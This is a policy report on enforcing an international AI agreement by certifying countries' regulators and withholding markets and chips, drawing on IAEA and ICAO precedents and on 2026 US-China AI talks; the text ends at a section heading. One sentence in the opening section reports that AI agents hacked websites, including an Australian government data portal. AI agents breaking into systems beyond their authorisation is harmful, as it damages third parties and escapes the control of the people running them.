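# Enforcing an AI agreement without the Security Council by certifying countries and withholding chips and markets

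## Why an AI agreement needs enforcement, and what the Security Council veto blocks

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would consist of promises between governments about what each will allow on its own territory. Many proposals focus on the training run, the weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialized chips that produce a new AI model. A government that joined might promise to require companies to get a licence before starting a run above a certain size, to test new models before release, and to admit inspectors.

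Governments could sign an AI agreement and then ignore it, so proposals usually also set out what happens to a country that breaks it. In one approach, borrowed from nuclear arms control, an agency inspects countries and the United Nations Security Council punishes violators. Another approach leaves out the Council. An international body judges whether each country regulates AI adequately, and other countries deny any country that fails access to their markets, data centres or advanced chips.

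### How a state could break an AI agreement

The easiest way for a country to break an AI agreement is to do nothing. If it promises to license large training runs but never sets up a licensing office, a company there can carry out a prohibited run without any official ordering it. A government can also pass an adequate law and then not apply it to the country's leading AI firm, which outsiders will find harder to detect because the law itself complies with the agreement. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a post for the research centre GovAI, Trager, Kreps and Harack treat both lax rules and unenforced rules as grounds for refusing to certify a country.

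Other breaches take more effort. A military laboratory might secretly carry out the run. Customs officers might let chips be shipped on to a country outside the agreement. A government might rent out computing power to foreign developers whose own authorities would have stopped them. One such host is enough to make a rule ineffective, even if every other country follows it.

Other countries have a stake in this because harm from AI crosses borders. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

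An agreement doesn't necessarily need penalties. Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. When they fall short, the cause is often an understaffed ministry or a vague clause, and money and advice help more than punishment. But many of those treaties require little beyond what the signatories would have done anyway, while limits on AI would require a lot. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, US president Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A government that believes this has a strong motive to cheat and will suspect its rivals of having the same motive. Even a government that would rather comply will then want some assurance that others will be punished for a breach.

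Timing also matters because people can copy a model once its training run ends. A penalty imposed two years later cannot undo the run, though it may deter the next offender.

### Referral to the Security Council, and the veto

The nuclear precedent relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board agrees that the state has not complied, Article XII of the agency's statute requires it to call on the state to remedy the breach and to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board decides such questions by majority vote, so an accused state cannot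 block the finding alone.

The agency's own penalties are slight. The Board can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and suspend the offender's membership privileges. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council.

The Council has broad powers on paper. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a situation a threat to the peace, order every UN member to cut trade, finance and transport links with the offender, and authorize force as a last resort. This report calls the Council's binding decisions "Council measures". They oblige all 193 member states, including those that would rather keep trading. Under Article 103 of the Charter, these obligations override any other treaty, so a government can cut off trade on the Council's orders even if a trade agreement forbids it. The Council has used these powers over the nuclear programmes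 of North Korea and Iran.

The Security Council's voting rule makes enforcement difficult. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can vote on sanctions or force against itself. In February 2022, eleven members voted for a draft resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. A permanent member can also veto action against an ally. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend sanctions, not order them.

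The veto is a worse problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the five countries that hold the veto. The treaty bans everyone else from acquiring the bomb, so the Council could enforce that ban without acting against a permanent member. An AI agreement worth having would need to bind the United States and China, which The Straits Times describes as the world's two leading AI powers. The countries most likely to host a prohibited training run could then veto the response to it.

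### Certification and market sanctions

As an example of the alternative, suppose that a country with a permanent seat on the Council allows a prohibited run. An international body reviews the country's AI law and how its regulator applies it, then withdraws the country's certification. A second country already has a statute barring AI products from uncertified countries, so its authorities turn away the offender's software and any machines that contain it. A third country, home to firms that make AI chips, refuses export licences for shipments to the offender. Both countries act under their own law and nobody refers the matter to the Council, so the offender cannot veto either measure.

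Trager and colleagues call their certifying body the International AI Organization (IAIO) and model it on the international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. Their proposal excludes AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it would not cover the secret military run mentioned above.

Jurisdictional certification is a finding by an international body that a country's rules and enforcement meet an agreed standard. It applies to countries, not firms, so a careful company gets no credit if its country doesn't meet the standard. An uncertified jurisdiction is a country that never sought certification, failed to obtain it or lost it.

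Conditional market access is a rule in a state's domestic law that lets in goods or services only from certified countries. Chip supply denial means that supplier states refuse to let advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, go to a given country. An import ban takes customers away from the target country's companies, while a chip ban limits what those companies can build.

Cloud access means using AI chips in a data centre over a network without owning them. A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them abroad this way. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on the overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "Decentralized market sanctions" are all import, cloud and chip restrictions that each state imposes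 under its own law, without a Council decision.

Proposals rely on chips because supplier states can withhold them far more easily than software. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it almost for free, and a developer who has published a model cannot recall it. Chips have to be physically shipped across borders. Advanced ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a large training run takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea dominates advanced memory, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out. A handful of governments acting together could, in principle, cut a country off from advanced chips.

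Withholding chips has limits. Chips already inside the country keep working, smugglers can bring in more, and the target can try to make its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licences let them buy, because China was building up its own chip industry. He said that industry was "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's policy. The target may also have something the suppliers need. China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The Standard, and the chip industry depends on some of those minerals.

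### Five questions for comparing the cases

No certification scheme for AI has operated, so the evidence has to come from other fields and from existing controls on chips. Those cases can be compared on five questions.

1. Who finds the breach, and who can block that finding? At the IAEA a majority of the Board decides. Some bodies work by a consensus rule, under which an objection by any member can block a decision, and then the accused may need only one friend in the room.

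2. Who imposes the sanction, and do they have to? Council measures bind every UN member. A national import ban binds only the officials of the country that passed it, and the next government can repeal it.

3. What does the target lose, and can it replace the loss? A small economy without its main export market may give in quickly. A large one can sell at home, buy from somebody else or build its own supply.

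4. Does the sanction reach a permanent member of the Council? Getting around the veto solves a legal problem. Whether other governments dare to shut out a country of that size, which can retaliate, is a separate matter.

5. How does the sanction end? The veto works in both directions here: where Council measures have no expiry date, one permanent member can keep them in place against the wishes of everyone else. Under decentralized sanctions each state decides for itself when to stop, and a target that cannot tell what would satisfy them all has less reason to change its behaviour.

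### Where things stood in late November 2026

No AI agreement in force contains a penalty for a state that breaks it. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far only held talks. Their first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to hold another round by November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both report these two commitments, and neither mentions any limit on what the two countries may build. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not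 going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel is meant for emergencies. If AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, the first government would need a way to assure the second that it had not ordered an attack. On November 16 the broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Press accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, reported no launch. The channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line, two points raised by Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times.

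The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting included a general promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

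It is unclear how much further Trump would go. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Frudd reported in The Epoch Times that Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on joint guardrails. Parallel domestic rules would fit both remarks, but a treaty with inspectors and penalties would conflict with the first. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that another round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27. Before the summit, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

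Meanwhile, the United States and China have each been gathering partners. On November 15 the US State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries, including Japan and South Korea, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Withholding chips would depend on some of these governments. But the declaration is not binding, and it sets no standard of AI regulation for countries to meet. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it has 37 members by The Standard's count. Within days of signing the US declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister was discussing AI cooperation with the Chinese leadership.

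## The proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for certifying countries. Two of its twelve authors were at Microsoft, and most of the others were at universities and research centres. The main tasks of the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would be to write minimum standards for how governments regulate advanced AI and to check whether each government meets them. The IAIO could refuse or withdraw a certificate, but only its member states could impose a penalty.

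Before the 2023 plan, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) used the same name in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* for a looser body that would start as an informal forum and publish non-binding guidelines. They thought governments knew too little about AI to agree on anything firmer, though they expected strong oversight and enforcement to become necessary in the long run. Both bodies would set standards, but the 2023 plan adds certificates for countries and trade penalties for those without one.

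### Standards and certificates

Trager and colleagues assume that countries with leading AI industries will regulate first, by licensing developers (or something close to it) and making them liable for harm. Regulators there would share their methods with other governments, agree on a minimum standard and work with the IAIO to keep it up to date. The standard would deal mainly with threats to public safety from "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose such threats. Trager and colleagues chose this focus because they think governments' interests overlap most on these threats. Countries could set stricter rules, and the EU and China could continue to disagree about privacy.

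Assessors would then examine each country's law and its capacity to enforce that law. Enforcement is much harder to judge, because an assessor has to find out whether the regulator employs engineers, whether it ever turns down an application and what happens to a firm that ignores it. The authors suggest judging countries by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering with a list of 11 outcomes, but they don't supply a list for AI. One outcome might be that no company in the country had trained a large model without a licence in the past year, though it isn't obvious how an assessor would verify this.

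Companies can already obtain AI certificates, for example under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but these assess the company rather than its country. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that the company has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for certifying AI systems themselves, through accredited assessors whose findings many countries would accept. Under either scheme, a careful developer in a country with lax rules could still sell abroad.

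Under the IAIO, a developer could not be certified separately from its country. That seems unfair to a developer in a country with weak rules, but it gives the developer a reason to lobby its government for better ones. It also makes the government answerable for a reckless developer that sells nothing abroad and would never apply for a certificate itself.

### What a certified country would have to license

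As an illustration, the authors sketch three kinds of licence that a country might have to require.

The first is for individual models. A developer would need it for any model whose training takes more than a set number of floating point operations, or FLOP (single additions and multiplications). The proposal gives 10²⁴ as an example. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator which data, training method and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would have technical means of checking that the run took place on the declared hardware. After training, the regulator would still control access to the model and require security against theft and forbidden kinds of retraining.

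Companies that train models above a certain size would also need their own licence. They would have to show that their systems were secure, that they followed official guidance on sharing models, and that they had complied in the past.

The third licence covers data centres above a certain size, for example those with more than 1,000 specialized chips. An operator could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project. It would also have to account for every specialized chip it bought, protect its customers' models from attackers and report customers who were training frontier models. This licence would matter most against a developer that never applies for the other two, because that developer would still need chips. Such a developer might spread a training run over several data centres to stay below the limit in each, but the authors hope that the operators' reports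 would let a regulator spot the pattern.

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold was low from the start. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five months before the paper appeared, and outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the threshold. Estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the threshold. Lawmakers have since chosen higher thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Even the best-known French and Canadian developers, Mistral and Cohere, fell below it on estimated computation.

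A model licence starting at 10²⁶ operations would cover almost no one outside the United States and China, while one starting at 10²⁴ would reach mid-sized firms in many countries. A thousand Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip in 2023, could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The proposed limits for models and data centres were therefore roughly consistent.

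They expected the threshold to change, but there are reasons to move it in either direction. The largest training runs keep growing, so a regulator that wants to watch only the leading firms has to keep raising it. But better methods produce the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train may take only 10²⁴ a few years later, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. A country with only small developers would probably vote for a high threshold, which would exempt its firms.

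### Shutting out products and withholding chips

Under the import rule, member states would admit AI products only if every country in the product's supply chain was certified. If a German carmaker built a driver-assistance system on a model from an uncertified country, other members would refuse to import the car, even if Germany was certified. In one place the proposal extends the rule to any AI used in developing a product, which might cover a shoe designed with the help of a chatbot from an uncertified country.

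A customs officer could not tell by looking at a shoe whether uncertified AI was used to make it. The authors concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that controls will have to evolve. They mention techniques for marking digital files and chain-of-custody auditing, in which auditors trace a product through each of its owners, as forestry schemes do with timber. Both depend on the cooperation of people along the chain. A developer in an uncertified country could publish a downloadable model, and a company elsewhere could build on it without telling anybody. The rule is much easier to enforce against a large firm that sells subscriptions through a registered office.

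The IAIO's rule does have an advantage over rules that apply only to the product. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the EU's AI rules change models that people use elsewhere. One view is that they mostly won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for Europe. The other is that they will, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much. The dispute matters less under the IAIO's rule, because a developer could not satisfy European officials with better paperwork if the problem was the law in its own country.

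The European Parliament has shown interest in using market access as leverage. In a report on copyright, it called for the EU to bar models whose training does not respect EU copyright, wherever the training takes place. This condition would apply to models rather than countries. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the call has no legal force.

Under the export rule, members would require certification before letting chips, models or AI products go to another country. The rule borrows from the groups of states that coordinate export controls on missile technology and chemical weapons ingredients. Those groups have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member doesn't sell what another has refused to sell.

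Under the proposal, a certificate would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because supplier states would still have other reasons to refuse. This could remove much of China's incentive to regulate its AI industry. If the United States would withhold its best chips from a certified China anyway, because it regards China as a military rival, regulating would not improve China's access to them.

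The authors argue that the safety and security exceptions in trade law would permit both kinds of restriction.

### Civilian AI, national inspectors and no treaty

The proposal leaves military and intelligence systems out of the IAIO's remit for three reasons. First, private companies were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Second, several governments were already discussing rules for civilian AI. Third, arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so the proposal does not make civilian regulation wait for it. The proposal also reflects a hope that methods for monitoring companies would later be useful for monitoring armies.

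The exclusion is easy to exploit, because a government can put a prohibited run outside the IAIO's jurisdiction by commissioning it for its defence ministry. This was easier to treat as a marginal case in 2023 than it is now that an American president describes AI as a contest that one country will win.

In the civilian field, national regulators would inspect the companies, and the IAIO would assess the regulators. The main reason is that countries with leading developers do not want foreign officials to see how those developers build their models. Some states are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A national regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company and the international body, and could act sooner because it is already in the country. The nuclear precedent for international inspection is also weaker than it looks, since the United States and China have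 never had to accept the inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of other states.

Small or poor countries may not be able to afford a regulator with the necessary skills, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them. Its staff would do the technical work at the government's request, and the government would still impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of building an agency, retraining its staff whenever standards changed and protecting its data from hackers. Other countries might also trust the result more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, saying that a sign that the building's owner had inspected the lift would not be as credible.

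By the same reasoning, members might refuse to trade with some countries unless those countries accept outside monitoring. The authors include this as an option but warn that it would be controversial and could make an ordinary certificate less valuable.

They reject referral to the Security Council as too political and too slow for a fast-changing technology. Under their plan, the penalties would already be in members' laws when the IAIO withdrew a certificate, so nobody would need to negotiate a resolution. That would save time at the last stage, but someone would still have to detect the breach, hear the accused government and reach a decision. The plan includes no timetable for these steps.

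They also think a treaty is unnecessary. States would follow the standards because their access to trade depended on it, and several international bodies began without treaties, including ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names. Harack's lecture slides, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024), list the lack of a treaty among the plan's advantages. Without one, the IAIO would be quicker to set up, but a member could also repeal its import ban without breaking any international obligation. Whether that member would lose anything by doing so depends on which version of the plan governments adopted.

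### The weak version and the strong version

In the weak version, which Harack calls "basic", members can choose whether to adopt the import and export restrictions. The strong version makes both mandatory, because the IAIO would certify only countries that had written them into their own law.

Every country benefits when a violator is punished, but those that impose sanctions lose trade, so each government would rather leave the task to others. In the strong version, a government that fails to punish a violator becomes a violator too and risks its own certificate. Enforcement is then the default, and governments that want to avoid it have to agree to change the rules.

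Trager and colleagues say that similar requirements have worked in parts of shipping. The International Maritime Organization audits how well governments apply its standards but cannot punish them. Port authorities, however, can detain ships from a country that falls short or refuse them entry, and a ship that has dealt with a non-compliant port can face inspections and delays at its next stop. They also cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were more likely to achieve their aims. The IAIO would not be based on a treaty, so that finding supports the proposal only indirectly.

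The strong version would be harder to launch, since each founder would have to pass the restrictions and accept the loss of trade. The proposal would allow some lead time before the requirement took effect. The paper also warns that the departure of a key country could set off a cascade, in which other members drop back to the weak version or the whole arrangement collapses. Losing a few large markets might be enough to trigger this cascade.

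"By default" is also a little optimistic, because a legislature can write a waiver into its import ban, as the US Congress has done in many sanctions laws. If a government used such a waiver for an ally, the IAIO would have to withdraw the certificate of the government that granted the waiver. The political dispute would move from national governments to the IAIO's board, which might be no more willing to take it on.

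### An invented example

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how a cascade could work. Suppose certification gives a country access to members' markets and chips. Let *s* be the share of world markets that require a certificate, and let *k* be the country's dependence on members' chips, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Market access is worth 4*s* to the country, and chip access is worth 3*k*. Regulating its own AI industry costs 1.5, and enforcing the trade restrictions against others costs 0.5.

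In the strong version a certified country has to pay both costs, so certification is worth having when

4*s* + 3*k* > 2

Suppose markets worth 0.6 of the world total require a certificate. A country that depends little on members' chips, with *k* = 0.2, gets 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 and stays. If one or more members with markets together worth 0.3 then leave, the country gets only 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which is less than 2, so it leaves too. A country with *k* = 0.9 gets 1.2 + 2.7 = 3.9 and stays.

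Each departure makes the next one likelier, as the following table shows.

| Share of world markets requiring a certificate (*s*) | Chip dependence (*k*) above which a country stays |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Any country stays |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.67 |

If the country with *k* = 0.2 has a market worth 0.1, its exit lowers *s* from 0.3 to 0.2. Before that exit, a third country with *k* = 0.35 was better off inside, with a payoff of 2.25. Its payoff from staying then falls to 1.85, so it leaves too.

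Heavy dependence on chips keeps a country in the organization only while the chip suppliers are members. If a major supplier leaves, *k* falls for everybody. The country that had *k* = 0.9 might drop to 0.2, and it would then leave too. The United States is both a very large market and the home of Nvidia, so an American exit would reduce both the chip term and the market term.

The table also shows that a founding group with a fifth of world markets would attract only countries with *k* above 0.4, so its first members would need to include chip suppliers or a very large market.

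In the weak version, the country with *k* = 0.2 keeps its 3.0 whether or not it enforces anything, so it saves 0.5 by not enforcing. But if its market is worth 0.1, its decision leaves every other certified country 0.4 worse off. Each of those countries can reason the same way, and if they all do, no market requires a certificate, no supplier withholds chips and the certificate is worthless. In the strong version, the same country would give up 3.0 to save 0.5. Even if it also stopped regulating, it would save only 2.0.

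If China would not get American chips even with a certificate, and can make its own, then 3*k* is close to zero, and certification would be worthwhile for China only if more than half of world markets required it. Even that threshold may be too low, because the formula ignores how much a country of China's size can sell at home.

The formula may make the scheme look more fragile than it is, because it treats regulation purely as a cost of getting the certificate. For a government that would regulate its AI industry anyway, because its citizens want it, the only added cost is the 0.5 for enforcement. With *k* = 0.2, that government would stay even after the large market had left, since 1.8 is well above 0.5. The governments that regulate only for the sake of trade would still leave in the cascade.

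### Who decides that a country has failed

The proposal calls for a board with members from countries at the frontier of AI, from other countries, and from technical and civil society groups. One suggested model is the IAEA, which reserves ten seats on its board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAEA's outgoing board decides which countries those are, so the list can change as new countries catch up. The rationale is that the leading AI states might not join without some extra influence.

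A reserved seat does not give a country a veto, since the IAEA's board decides by majority. Whether a country could block a decision depends on how many votes it takes to withdraw a certificate, which the proposal leaves open. It discusses consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states. Under a strict consensus rule, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. This veto would come at an earlier stage than one in the Security Council, because there would be no official finding for anyone to act on.

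Another proposed option is to weight votes by the size of each country's economy, but this could create a veto by accident. In a founding group of the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea, the United States would have about half the total weight, so it could block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. Simple majority voting with equal votes avoids this, but then a large AI power has to accept that smaller countries can vote to close their markets to its companies.

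The proposal acknowledges that the interests of the Security Council's permanent members diverge more on AI than on nuclear proliferation or aviation safety, so it leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations. One of its summaries describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit. A private body would have no government delegates to cast a veto. But governments constantly complain that they have too little say over the decisions of ICANN, the proposal's example of such a body, and an IAIO ruling could harm a country far more than a ruling on domain names.

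Countries could also carry out their own assessments, as the US aviation regulator does alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization. If the IAIO's board deadlocked, a member could still close its market based on its own findings. The target country could not block the closure, but it could plausibly call it protectionism, and other members would have no common finding to follow.

### Protecting secrets

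National inspection keeps most technical secrets within each country, but the IAIO would need some of them, because writing good standards requires knowing what current methods can do. For example, if a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the FLOP threshold should probably fall, but reporting the discovery to an international body might reveal it to rivals. According to the proposal, a regulator could estimate such gains from the computation a model used and its test scores, without seeing the method.

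For more sensitive matters, they look to how the IAEA began to handle intelligence after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq in the 1990s. The agency had staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited access to a few people, punished leaks and let governments brief the director general privately. A state could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why it was needed. Other states would have to take the need on trust, and the authors admit that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer states. They expect that frontier states will still withhold some information that would serve the public if shared.

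The "firewall" makes enforcement harder. If a national regulator covers up a breach by its country's leading company, the IAIO has few ways of finding out. It could look at the regulator's records, but the regulator writes those itself. The authors suggest that the IAIO might track who owns specialized AI chips and where they are, somewhat as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. That would give assessors one source of evidence that didn't come from the regulator under review, though it wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

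### Whether there are regulators to certify

The plan assumes that working national regulators exist, but in late 2026 many are missing or weak. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build, and almost all the evaluation bodies lack the power to act on their findings.

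A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), includes the two leading countries. A group co-led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors, rated 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. More than half had fairly stable laws, policies and ethical rules. Only five had comparable arrangements for limiting risks when companies deploy models, and six for reporting incidents. Fewer than 30 percent had them for recognizing each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, which the IAIO would depend on. Because the ratings rely on public information, they probably reflect what governments have announced better than what they do.

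The EU comes closest to the proposal. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the European Commission and evaluate risks, which is a weaker requirement than a licence before training. Schwab and colleagues summarize an argument by the analyst Anton Leicht that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even in the EU.

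A licence for training runs would be new in China, which has rules for particular uses of AI, including generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and, most recently, AI agents. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research that never reaches it.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The World Internet Conference group lists memoranda on federal agencies' responsibilities and a standards initiative for AI agents. The US standards institute's risk framework is voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 puts duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. The IAIO could conceivably certify California on its own, but the state could not adopt the import and export restrictions that the strong version requires, because foreign trade is a federal matter.

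Leicht also argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. The IAIO partly avoids this problem because the other members would not need American consent to close their own markets. Schwab and colleagues also report an argument by Chatham House researchers that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

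Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but that deadline has passed. The UK held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, and no certifying body followed. The 2026 report that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led recommends shared testing methods, joint incident reporting and gradual mutual recognition of test results. It does not propose trade penalties for countries that fall short. The group states that the report doesn't represent any individual contributor's position.

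In their summary for GovAI, Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and rely on trade pressure to bring in the rest. If founders needed to have adequate rules in place, the United States would not qualify today. In the strong version, once the lead time had passed, the EU and any other founders would have to ban American AI products, which their own companies and ministries use every day. They could avoid that by setting a standard low enough for the United States to meet, or by choosing the weak version and leaving each member free not to enforce.

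## Aviation: safety audits by ICAO and flight bans by states

The proposed IAIO borrows much of its design from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO writes safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments enforce them, but it cannot ground an aircraft. When a government does badly in an audit, other governments each decide under their own laws whether that country's airlines may still land.

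### The duty to recognize certificates

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under that treaty, each aircraft that flies abroad is registered in one country, which certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly. Other countries can't fully inspect every arriving plane, so they rely on the certificate.

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, member states must recognize one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a country's requirements fall below that minimum, other members may reject its certificates and turn away its aircraft, but the article doesn't oblige them to. Aviation therefore resembles the weak version of the IAIO, in which penalties are optional.

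The convention makes a flight ban compulsory in one case. Under Article 87, members must close their airspace to an airline if ICAO's Council, its 36-state governing body, has ruled that the airline is defying the final decision in a dispute between governments. States have never had to apply this ban.

### What the auditors ask

For its first half-century ICAO mostly trusted its members to apply the standards. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in 1999 it launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains the method. Auditors work through a list of questions about the national aviation authority, 790 of them in the edition used in those years. They mark each one satisfactory or not satisfactory, and skip any that don't apply (a country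 that builds no aircraft needs no rules on aircraft design). The score is called effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 750 applicable questions scores 80 percent. Every question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a working regulator. The table gives the average score on each element for the 159 states that ICAO tracked over ten years.

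| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | An aviation authority with enough money and people | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Technical staff | Inspectors with set qualifications and regular training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
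| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on airlines and crews before they start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections after they have started | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Problems fixed on time, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.5 to 68.7 percent. Most of the gain came from laws, staffing and guidance (elements 1 to 5), which rose by an average of 9.6 points, while licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems rose by only 3.7. The gap is very wide in West and Central Africa, where countries average 82.6 percent on legislation, above the world average, but 35.7 percent on resolving safety issues. Governments apparently find it much easier to pass the laws auditors look for than to make airlines obey them. An AI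 certifier should expect the same, and a plan that checked only AI statutes would pass many countries that don't enforce them.

Audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out about 40 in the three years to 2024, and at that pace it would need well over a decade to audit all its members. It picks countries by risk and makes shorter visits between audits, but a score can still become badly outdated. Costa Rica scored 89.7 percent in 2017 and kept that score until an audit in late 2025 lowered it to 61.9 percent, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. American inspectors had already found in 2019 that the country fell short of ICAO's standards.

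A country's ICAO audit score can rise quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91.4 percent in April 2026, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria improves in aviation safety rating to 91.4% after ICAO audit* (2026), though ICAO had not yet confirmed the figure. The new score came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a government has fixed faults found earlier. Because these missions look mainly at old failures, they are more likely to raise a score than lower it.

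### The red flag

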